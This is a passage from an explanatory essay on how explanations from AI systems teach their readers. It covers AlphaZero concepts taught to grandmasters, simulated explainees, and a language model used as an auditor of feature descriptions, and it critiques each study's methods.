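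Still, the pattern makes sense, because Guo and colleagues' ideal agent knows how often each kind of explanation accompanies a correct verdict, and a participant who never hears the correct answers can't learn this. Ana is in the same position, because she will probably get one letter and never find out how reliable the lender's letters are. A clerk who reads hundreds of explanations and later sees which decisions the lender reversed could learn to use the explanations much better.

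### Teaching chess to grandmasters

An explainer can also use a model of the learner to choose what to teach. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. They looked for patterns in its internal activations that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse ones, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.

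Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student to find out which concepts they could teach. It could play chess but chose the same move as its teacher in less than 20% of the positions that illustrated a concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved more than when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so it had learned something specific from the examples. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because these were not distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games compared with human games.

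Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Without any verbal description of the concepts, each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
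| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

Schut and colleagues give the fourth gain as 6 points, but the scores they report differ by 9. Together, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and worse on 2.

These are impressive gains for players who had little left to learn from other people, but the experiment had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned from the solutions to look for surprising moves in general, though they think this is less likely for players who already look for such moves all the time. A comparison group that studied surprising moves unrelated to the concepts being tested could have settled the question. Schut and colleagues had made a similar comparison with the student network,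 but they had only four grandmasters, and each puzzle took a lot of time.

The experiment also can't show that the student network helped, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed the selection. To test whether modelling the learner helps, researchers would have to teach people some of the rejected concepts too. If people learned those just as well, the student network would have been a poor predictor of what humans can learn.

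### Programs in place of readers

The student network is an example of a *simulated explainee*, a program that receives explanations so that researchers can see what it does with them. In 2017, Dhurandhar and colleagues had already allowed the recipient of an explanation to be a program. In work from 2021 and 2022, Valerie Chen and colleagues developed simulations for particular uses of explanations. They trained a program to predict an outcome of interest from explanations, then tested it on new explanations produced by the same method. If even a program trained for the task can't predict the outcome from an explanation, people may not be able to either.

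But people may not be able to use an explanation that a program can use. According to Yang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues compared their simulations with people only qualitatively, using data from other laboratories. Yang and colleagues add that their own earlier neural network, which also stood in for the explainee, correlated only weakly with people's answers. Their newer formula agrees with people much better, but it needs people to guess the labels and draw maps for every photograph. They suggest that a program might eventually draw the maps, which would make the method much easier to use.

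Guo and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-14B, in place of people. They asked it to judge whether another model had been trained on toxic comments. Qwen saw a text, the other model's continuation, and descriptions of up to five features active inside that model. An ideal agent could get nearly all the available information from three descriptions. Qwen's accuracy did not improve with one or two descriptions, and rose by 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five.

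Guo and colleagues conclude that the reader failed to use much of the information and might benefit from training. This is plausible, because the ideal agent knows how often each feature goes with toxic training data, while Qwen's instructions contained no solved examples. But Guo and colleagues did not compare Qwen's answers with people's. Qwen also wrote the descriptions it later read, so it may have found them easier to interpret than a person would. The results are directly relevant if a language model will do the auditing, but they provide little evidence about human auditors.

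A simulated reader can also affect estimates of how much people have left to learn. In a medical example about whether to order a biopsy, Guo and colleagues inferred doctors' decisions by applying fixed rules to written reports on chest X-rays. The theoretic value and the human-complementary value were both about 0.12, which would mean the decisions contained almost none of the useful information in the patients' records. Real doctors may miss that information, but the rules may also be a poor substitute for a doctor's judgement.

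Simulations are still useful for narrowing down the options. The lender could write twenty versions of its letter, give each to a language model along with only the information Ana has, and see which record the model chooses to check. The lender could then try the three best versions on real customers. It should also include a few rejected versions, to test whether the letters that work best on the model also work best on customers.

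For this purpose, a simulated reader has to make the mistakes that people make, but it doesn't have to be as intelligent as possible. People trusted the program more when Lai and Tan showed them random heatmaps. An ideal agent would have ignored the heatmaps, so a simulation based on one would have rated them as harmless.
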